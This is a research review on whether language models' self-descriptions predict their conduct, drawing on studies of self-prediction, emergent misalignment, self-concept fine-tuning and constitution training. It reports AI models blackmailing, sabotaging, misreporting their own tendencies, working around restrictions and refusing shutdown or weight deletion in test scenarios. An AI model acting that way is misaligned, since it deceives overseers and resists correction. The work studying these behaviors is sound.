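A self-description that fits every assistant about equally well may be largely true, but it is not a tracking self-image in the sense used for people. It would stay the same if this model started to behave worse than the others.

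### The flattering shift

Models predicted less misconduct when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehavior, models that saw only a description of the test predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves (95% confidence interval from 11 to 19 points). When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On the exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, models that saw only a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves than for agents in general.

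Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. But the shift was in the same direction on all six tests of misbehavior, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

A model can predict better conduct for itself than for other agents and still be accurate about itself. On the test that rewarded wrong answers, models' predictions for themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On the lying test, both predictions were too low, by 34 points for the models themselves and 19 points for agents in general.

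Models denied misconduct more strongly when the question made the misconduct obvious. One small Gemini model, given a neutral description of the test, predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero, a less informative answer, once the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

This resembles impression management in people, but the models may not be hiding anything they know. Survey researchers sometimes ask people only how many behaviors on a list apply to them, so that nobody has to admit to a particular one. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four tests, and the answers did not correlate with behavior. If the models had accurate knowledge but were reluctant to state it, this method should have recovered some of it. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge, however, that their experiments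 can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

A model that predicts it will never misbehave can also be correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let someone die in 20 attempts at each of 24 versions of the scenarios. A prediction of zero would match this conduct perfectly, but a correlation can't measure the match because the behavior never varied, so the averages for that test leave these models out. As with people, predictions can be consistent with conduct without correlating with it. These models may have recognized the scenarios as tests, which the study couldn't check.

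### Leading models and fine-tuning

The study found no clear evidence that more capable models know themselves better. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only .02 higher for the leading models than for the small ones. The confidence interval runs from −.12 to .17, so the study found no detectable gain but can't exclude a moderate one. Across all twelve entries, those that did better on exam questions also tended to predict their own behavior better from a description (*r* = .48), though with so few entries this could be chance. Reasoning improved predictions from the exact items for two of the three leading models, but it also improved their answers about AI agents in general.

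Blandfort and Pawar also tried to create self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior. They measured how often each model answered yes to various kinds of questions and trained it to predict those rates. They then tested whether it could predict, on new kinds of questions, how much more often it endorsed a behavior when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". This habit varies a lot between models, so a generic description of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

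The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with its behavior before and after training, and how much the training changed that behavior.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its old behavior | Average change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
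| Qwen 2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior. But the training also changed that behavior, because the same internal settings affect both how a model behaves and what it says about itself. A person who studies a diary of her habits might similarly end up with different ones.

After training, Qwen's predictions matched its old behavior better than its new behavior, so it was partly describing how it used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behavior changed most. But Llama's predictions matched its new behavior better, so this explanation fits Llama less well. Training may have moved Llama's behavior closer to how it had learned to describe itself, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

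The improvement was also narrow. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior on other tests rose only from .18 to .19. The researchers suggest that a model already has information about its next reply while it processes a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But processing a single prompt doesn't give it information about how often it lies across hundreds of situations.

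This hypothesis implies that a model's skill at predicting its next sentence is poor evidence that it can describe its own character accurately. Models can still sometimes describe their own tendencies, since some report their own misalignment after retraining.

### Self-ratings and advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with the advice the models gave. They adapted 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness to fit an assistant that advises people, then turned each into realistic requests for advice. For example, a statement in favor of thinking about the future might become a question from someone choosing between retirement savings and a year of travel.

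Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and answered every request 20 times. For this comparison, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed. Otherwise, a model that generally favors empathy might seem inconsistent just because it advised against an empathetic act that nearly everyone would think unwise.

All 25 models rated themselves below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results can be consistent, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of recommendations. A model could hold that people should usually think before they act and that acting quickly was right in most of these dilemmas.

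A second result avoids this problem. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model gave more advice in line with the statements it agreed with most. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative, so stronger agreement went with less advice of that kind. They caution that these negative trends show that agreement fails to predict advice, more than that models have a stable tendency to do the opposite of what they say.

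Advice is also only one kind of conduct. For example, a person can be cautious with her own money and still tell a friend to book an expensive trip.

### How the question changes the gap

Part of the gap between what models say and what they choose may come from requiring them to answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. One ranking came from asking the models which of two values matters more, and another from their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

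When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing the values directly, and left those answers out when building the ranking. The correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B.

Sixteen values make 120 pairs. If a model has a clear preference in only half of them, forcing a choice in the other 60 adds answers that may depend mostly on wording or order. Without those answers, the ranking is based on the model's firmer preferences and predicts its choices better.

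But when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation between stated values and choices fell to around zero or below for many models. Many models answered "depends" or "equal preference" to most dilemmas, which left too few choices to rank their values reliably. Because the same models can give such different results, a single figure for the gap means little unless we know how the questions were asked.

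Neither procedure is always the right one. "It depends" may be the most accurate answer when a model is asked whether privacy matters more than justice, but a model that has to act can't always answer that way. The dilemmas were also imaginary, so the study mostly compares two kinds of statement, rather than statements with actions.

The researchers also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This is a little like the moral reminders psychologists have given people, and it was no more reliable than those reminders. It brought a few models' choices closer to their stated values, but it moved many other models' choices further away, including those of the Claude models.

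### The reasons models give

A model that predicts its choices badly might still correctly report why it made them. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* by having models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for a drug were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how well patients keep taking it). Neither option was better on all four. The model chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

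From thousands of earlier choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. Their formula is

log odds of choosing A = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

Each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, each *b* is the weight of that attribute, and *b*₀ allows for a general preference for the option labeled A.

Suppose a model has no such preference and gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1.0 and durability 0.4. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety, two levels better on durability and equal on adherence. The log odds of choosing A are then 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.3, which is a probability of about 79%. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If the model says it chose A for its durability, its stated reason doesn't match the one inferred from its behavior.

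The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the attribute they named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time, though a model could do better than that just by naming an attribute on which its chosen option was better.

The models' stated reasons differed from the inferred ones 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most equally, but only 11% of the time in the quarter with the clearest leading attribute. So the models' explanations were fairly accurate when one consideration dominated.

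Freedman and Toni also tested the mismatches by removing information. In 314 cases where the stated and inferred reasons differed, removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36% of the time. An intervention like this is better evidence about causes than a correlation. The stated reason often seemed to matter too, but some choices would have changed anyway, because the models sometimes chose differently when given the same problem again.

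### When stated preferences do predict behavior

The most favorable results for self-report come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the same models to advise a user about where to donate. They report rank correlations, which compare the order of two lists.

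The correlation between a model's preferences and its advice on pairs of recipients ranged from .94 to .98. These correlations are very high, but asking which organization a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support.

The models' refusals are more informative, because the researchers didn't ask for them. Models often declined to recommend either recipient, and they did so more when they liked the recipients less, with correlations between .57 and .83. Three of the models said they had to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals involving their least-preferred recipients, compared with 1% or 2% for their most-preferred.

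The models' preferences had much less influence on how well they performed a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and said that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%.

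The study found no effect of preferences on longer tasks in which models used software tools, but it compared only ten recipients on these tasks and could easily have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had said they preferred in return for better work. They conclude that consistent preferences in choice tasks are not evidence that those preferences motivate models elsewhere.

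The safest reading is that stated preferences predict behavior best when the behavior is close to what the model was asked about. They are therefore useful for predicting a model's advice, but much less useful for predicting how hard it will work or whether it will follow a rule. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when they have a task to complete. If so, preferences could affect behavior more when instructions are vague.

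In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Such conduct therefore isn't confined to simulated settings. But incidents like these can't be used to measure the correlation between self-description and conduct, because a list of failures leaves out comparable occasions when the model behaved well and doesn't include the model's predictions of what it would do on each occasion.

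### Comparison with human questionnaires

The .24 for models and the .22 that Hertz and Krettenauer found for people measure different things. The .22 shows that people who say morality matters more to them behave somewhat better than others. The .24 is a comparison across situations rather than across people, and it shows that a model can predict to some extent where it will behave worse. Someone might know which situations tempt her to lie without knowing whether she lies more than her neighbors.

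Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something, while people taking Aquino and Reed's scale rate how much moral traits matter to them. A person can give a sincere rating without predicting how she will behave.

A generic description can also raise the models' figure much more than the human one. If everyone who filled in a moral identity questionnaire described people in general, their answers would be about the same and couldn't predict who behaves better. The human figure is a correlation across people, so it must reflect some difference between them, even if that difference is partly a habit of flattering themselves on every questionnaire. The models' figure is a correlation across situations, which can arise without any difference between individuals. The human figure, though small, is therefore better evidence that self-descriptions carry information about the individual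 who gives them.

Researchers could make the human evidence comparable by asking people how often they would lie, cheat or give in to pressure in a range of situations, and how often people in general would. They would also have to observe what each person did in those situations and check whose behavior the answers fit best.

Researchers could also ask many models how much honesty matters to them and check whether those that rate it higher are more honest. Taubenfeld and colleagues' ranking of 25 models on four traits comes closest to this. But 25 models provide less independent evidence than 25 people, because several come from the same developer and many have probably learned from similar text.

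Models predict less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, much as most people, including the prisoners in Sedikides and colleagues' study, rate themselves above average on moral traits. The causes may be quite different. People may want to think well of themselves or impress others, whereas a model may have learned in safety training that "I would not do that" is the right reply to a question about misconduct. Training could teach this reply without giving the model any wish to look good or making it less likely to do what it denies.

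## Training experiments that change a model's self-description or its conduct

A language model's self-description is much easier to change in isolation than a person's. Researchers can fine-tune one copy on statements about itself, keep another copy unchanged, and give both the same tests thousands of times. They can also retrain a model to behave worse and check whether its self-description gets worse too.

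### Changing conduct

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) began by changing models' conduct. They used emergent misalignment, an effect in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained the harmful models on correct answers or secure code.

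To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts that invited insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and similar responses, and had another model score the answers. They also asked each model in several ways whether it was harmless or harmful. In one version, they told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and checked which language it used.

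The models' self-descriptions changed along with their behavior, even though the training examples didn't describe the models. Across 15 models (three originals, six harmful ones and six retrained ones), measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of .79. Some of this correlation comes from the three originals, which all scored close to zero on both measures. Among the other twelve, the published averages imply a correlation of about .66.

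The table shows the results for the trivia models. Each cell gives measured harm, then self-rated harm, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model size | Original | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | .07 / .00 | .80 / .64 | .18 / .00 |
| Mini | .08 / .00 | .60 / .59 | .52 / .26 |
| Nano | .07 / .06 | .73 / .63 | .60 / .17 |
| **Average** | **.07 / .02** | **.71 / .62** | **.43 / .14** |

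Retraining on correct answers seems to have improved the models' self-descriptions more than their conduct. Self-rated harm fell to .14 on average, while measured harm stayed at .43, mostly because of the two smaller models.

This gap is hard to interpret because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, about 65% of prompts will get at least one harmful answer in ten tries. A model that rates itself as only slightly harmful could be right about how it usually behaves. Scoring the worst answer can also hide improvement. If the chance of a harmful answer falls from 20% to 10%, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer falls only from 89% to 65%.

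Blandfort and Pawar found that models could barely predict in which situations they would misbehave. This is compatible with a correlation of .79, because retraining greatly changed the models' overall level of harm, and a model can detect such a change without being able to predict its behavior case by case. Similarly, a man who has slept badly for months may know that he has become short-tempered but not know which of next week's meetings he will lose his temper in.

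The self-ratings may also be generic rather than specific to the model. A model trained on wrong answers no longer fits the generic description of a helpful assistant, but it could have switched to that of a malicious AI. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining themselves. They report no comparison with ratings of AI agents in general, so they cannot rule out that a retrained model would rate every AI as harmful.

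One explanation is that a model trained on the wrong answers learns to write as a malicious character would. Such a character gives harmful advice and, when asked, describes itself as harmful. The model's self-description would then be a tracking self-image, because it reflects a cause of the conduct.

Whether a model's self-description tracks its conduct also depends on the training data. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful example. For 87% to 93% of prompts, the copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries. When these copies had to choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit them better, they chose the misaligned one in at least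 96% of trials.

The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of prompts, respectively, but all three picked the aligned AI every time. The researchers also showed models one of their own answers next to an alternative and asked which they would be more likely to give. The insecure-code version chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

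A developer who used the two descriptions to screen for harmful models would have missed three of these six, because those three always picked the aligned AI. Ratings on a scale would have given some warning, since the same three rated their own misalignment at .28 to .41, compared with .04 for the original model.

In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity, Weckauff and colleagues found that the patterns linked to harmful behavior were nearly independent of those linked to self-rated misalignment. This suggests that training can change one without the other.

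### Changing the self-description

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed what models said about themselves and then looked at the models' choices. They began by asking what a model's "I" refers to. It could be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the process currently running, the family of models it belongs to, its goal or its preferences.

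They fine-tuned five open models on each of these answers, using 1,200 short dialogues per answer. For example, a model might learn that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. This is an advantage over the 1980 experiment in which adults described children as helpful, because the children were also shown what those adults wanted from them.

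The researchers then gave the models written scenarios. In one, an operator proposes deleting the model's weights and replacing them with a different set that works equally well. The model has to approve or decline.

Hao and Ho report that trained models were 8 to 52 percentage points more likely than untrained models to refuse to end whatever they identified with. Averaging the rates they list for each of the five models gives less consistent results.

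| What the model learned that "I" means | Proposed change | Untrained models refuse | Trained models refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Replace and delete them | 53% | 71% | +18 |
| Its running process | End it and start another | 29% | 62% | +32 |
| Its family of models | Retire the whole family | 39% | 82% | +43 |
| Its goal | Replace it | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Its preferences | Replace them | 97% | 91% | −6 |

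The increases of 8 to 52 points are closer to the differences between models trained on one answer and models trained on the other four. Preferences could hardly increase, because untrained models already refused nearly every time. One untrained model also declined to decide in most of these scenarios, so its rates are based on few answers.

Clearer evidence comes from another scenario, in which models had to choose which of their features to carry over to a second deployment. Before training, the five models ranked their weights first 0% to 22% of the time. After they were taught that they were their weights, they did so 75% to 100% of the time.

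The training didn't make the models resist change in general. Models that had learned to identify with their family refused the deletion of their weights only 5% of the time, compared with 53% before the training. But models that had learned to identify with their running process or their preferences became about 33 percentage points more likely to refuse the retirement of their family, even though they hadn't been trained to see it as part of themselves.

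If a model is its weights, shutting it down matters little as long as an identical copy keeps running. Models trained to identify with their weights approved handing their work to an identical deployment 74% of the time, and to an unrelated one 18% of the time. Models that identified with a single running process rarely approved either handover (11% and 5%), since both would end that process. Models without this training approved the identical deployment 47% of the time and the unrelated one 58%.

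The training dialogues gave no guidance on whether to approve a handover, so the models seem to have applied their definitions to new cases. This is good evidence that a self-description can affect choices. But the training may still have conveyed a value indirectly, because a model that learns when it "ends" can draw on much human writing in which people don't want to die.

Hao and Ho build on work by Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models to claim that they were conscious. According to Hao and Ho, this training alone changed the models' preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy.

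Weckauff and colleagues trained models on both the same consciousness data and harmful advice, and the order affected the results. When the consciousness examples came first, the models later rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on harmful advice, but they gave harmful answers about as often. We would expect this result if this part of the self-description did not influence conduct.

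When the consciousness examples came last, both self-rated misalignment and harmful answers decreased. But examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by about as much, so the improvement probably didn't come from the claim to be conscious.

All of Hao and Ho's results come from choices in written scenarios. None of the models had access to its own weights or could have stopped a shutdown. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and didn't check whether the effects survived further training.

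The self-images they installed also aren't moral ones. Learning that it is its weights teaches a model nothing about honesty or fairness, and protecting its weights isn't moral conduct. The study makes it more plausible that training a model to say "I am honest" would make it lie less, but it doesn't test this.

### Training on constitutions and reasons

Anthropic has tried to train models directly for good character. Its constitution for Claude describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make Claude act on those values in situations its training hadn't covered.

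The tests used fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then produced new responses with extra instructions, such as to be honest and open, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still behaved well but also discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

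The researchers got the same improvement from very different examples, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These examples totaled 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misconduct rate was 19%.

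They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories described what the AI was thinking and feeling, and many were about difficult but ordinary conversations with no opportunity for blackmail.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) explain more clearly how such documents might work. Midtraining is a stage between initial training on large amounts of text and later fine-tuning. The researchers midtrained models on documents about a model spec, which describes how a developer wants its model to behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of that behavior.

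In a simple demonstration, researchers gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently. One copy's documents attributed the taste to a preference for affordable things, and the other's attributed it to a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese, such as ones preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, fashion and transportation, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The documents had weaker effects without the cheese conversations.

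The same method reduced serious misconduct. The researchers wrote a spec that explained, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. The table shows how often two models misbehaved in scenarios where they might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Good examples with step-by-step reasoning | 48% | 14% |
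| Documents about the spec, then good examples | 5% | 7% |

The gap narrowed with many more examples. Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well when trained only on examples with reasoning, so the documents mainly reduced how many examples it needed.

### Self-image, reasons or examples

Anthropic's training included descriptions of the model's character, reasons for acting well, and examples of good conduct, so we can't conclude that giving the models a moral self-image made them behave better.

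Examples of good conduct can't fully explain the improvement. In Kutasov and colleagues' first experiments, the assistant behaved well in both sets of training responses, but training on one set reduced misconduct to 15% and training on the other reduced it to 3%. The more effective set contained more ethical reasoning and more self-description, such as "I am explicitly opposed to deception", so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

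The advice data are better evidence that reasons matter. They concern someone else's dilemma, so the assistant has fewer chances to describe its own character. A model trained on them might learn why falsifying a report is wrong and apply this when it could falsify one itself. But giving honest advice is also good conduct, and it may affect how the model describes itself.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons more directly by expanding a five-rule spec in two ways. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other, of the same length, added more detailed rules. Both reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with additional rules.

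There is also some evidence that a model's self-image affects its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that a different name partly detaches the model from the character it learned in safety training. If good conduct came only from knowing why sabotage is wrong, the name shouldn't matter much. However, the name may just be a cue that safety training linked with careful behavior.

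A model can learn a description of Claude without fully adopting it as a description of itself. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

The cheese experiment suggests how descriptions and examples might work together. In Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A model trained to prefer cream cheese might similarly infer its character from that preference, because the documents describe what kind of AI has it. Wrong trivia answers could suggest a malicious character in the same way. This is only an analogy, because the experiments don't show that models draw such inferences about themselves.

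Researchers could separate the three ingredients by training some copies of a model on statements that it is honest, others on reasons why honesty matters, others on examples of honest conduct, and others on each combination of these. If the statements reduced lying by themselves, or made the examples much more effective, that would be evidence that self-image affects conduct. None of these studies used such a design.

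### How long the effects last

After developers shape a model's character, they usually continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived this stage. But their experiment rewarded harmless behavior, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favorable result. It uses documents from Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) about AIs that choose either a good or a bad action. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about good choices, another on the same number about bad choices, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but gave them no safety training.

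The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but not significantly on tests where they carried out tasks as agents. In ordinary conversation, the model that had read about bad AIs sometimes behaved better than the one that had read about good AIs. These documents showed various AIs making choices, while many of the documents in Anthropic's study described Claude's own character in detail, which may be an important difference.

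In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. Their models assigned crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice of crew.

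When the charter and profit favored different crews, models trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the rules about as well as before and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often.

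This is the clearest case here of a description staying the same while conduct changes. Similarly, a person might still praise her company's code of ethics after a few weeks with colleagues who ignore it. The charter is a set of work rules rather than a full moral identity, but the result shows that a model's endorsement of a principle may reveal little about its choices.

The researchers also varied what it cost to follow the charter. Models that had seen no conflicting examples kept choosing the charter's crew as it became more expensive, while models that had seen the 2% of conflicting examples chose it less often as the price rose. When the researchers replaced the practice examples with reinforcement learning, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but chose the profitable crew.

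In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can become harmful in other ways. They first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behavior, hoping that cheating would not make it act like a bad AI in general.

The model came to describe cheating favorably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more harmful than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misconduct ranged from .37 to .55 across separate runs, compared with .25 to .36 for the other models. A short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the harm.

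Training on documents worked better when it created a new association. In one case, a model was trained on documents in which AIs that cheat judge actions mainly by their consequences. When the model learned to cheat, it began to reason more that way. Jose and Stastny think such training can form new associations more easily than it can override old ones. If they are right, it should be easier to teach a model that it has some unfamiliar trait than to change how it responds to a familiar kind of wrongdoing. But they tested only one model and one set of cheating tasks, and larger sets of documents might have a stronger effect.

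### Tests for a causal moral self-image

None of these studies was designed to show that a moral self-image causes a model's moral conduct, but together they suggest what evidence of this would look like. The tests in the table are inferred from the definition of a causal self-image and from these results, and are not an established procedure.

| Test | Closest result so far | Run on a moral self-image? |
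|---|---|---|
| Changing only the self-description shifts conduct as predicted | Models chose to protect what they had learned to call "I" (Hao and Ho) | No |
| The shift is specific to that self-description | The same models mostly became more willing to accept other changes, with some exceptions | No |
| It survives a cost | Models kept following a charter at higher prices, unless 2% of examples had favored profit (Baines and colleagues) | Only for work rules |
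| It survives without an audience | None | No |
| It survives further training | Constitution training did when later rewards favored harmless behavior (Kutasov and colleagues) | Partly, since reasons and good examples were mixed in |
| Removing the self-description removes it | Claude behaved worse under another name | Only in this rough form |

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on statements that it is an honest AI, without giving reasons or examples of honest conduct. The developer trains a second copy on the same statements about an unrelated AI. Both copies then do bookkeeping for a small shop, and sometimes a supplier refunds the shop too much.

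If the self-description matters, the first copy should report these mistakes more often than the second. If both copies improve equally, the statements probably worked by reminding the models of honesty or by suggesting how AIs usually behave. The developer would also check other conduct. A model that becomes more honest should report more refunds and admit more of its own errors, but it has no reason to become more generous. If it gets more cautious about everything, the training probably had a broader effect than giving it an honest self-image.

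To give reporting the refund a downside, the developer could set the model a savings target that it will miss if it reports the refund. To remove the audience, the developer could tell the model that nobody reviews these records. Removing the audience is harder than in experiments with people, because a model may treat any such statement as a sign of a test. Records from real bookkeeping would help, as long as the developer could check afterwards which mistakes the model had noticed.

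Some of the further training should encourage dishonesty. For example, the developer could fine-tune both copies on ordinary bookkeeping in which an excess refund is kept without disclosure in 2% of the examples. If the first copy still called itself honest but kept the money as often as the second, its self-image would no longer be influencing that conduct.

Removing the self-description may be the hardest part, because retraining the model to stop calling itself honest could also teach it to act dishonestly. Similarly, when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behavior, the training changed that behavior. Researchers might avoid this side effect by changing the model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) takes a related approach, steering models' choices through their internal representation of what the actor has done before.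 But a record of past deeds is not the same as a self-image, and researchers would still have to find the internal activity that corresponds to "I am honest".

If the developer removed the self-image and the model stopped reporting refunds, that would be strong evidence that the self-image had been causing its honesty. If the model kept reporting them, the self-image might still have helped establish the habit during training, but the habit would no longer depend on it.
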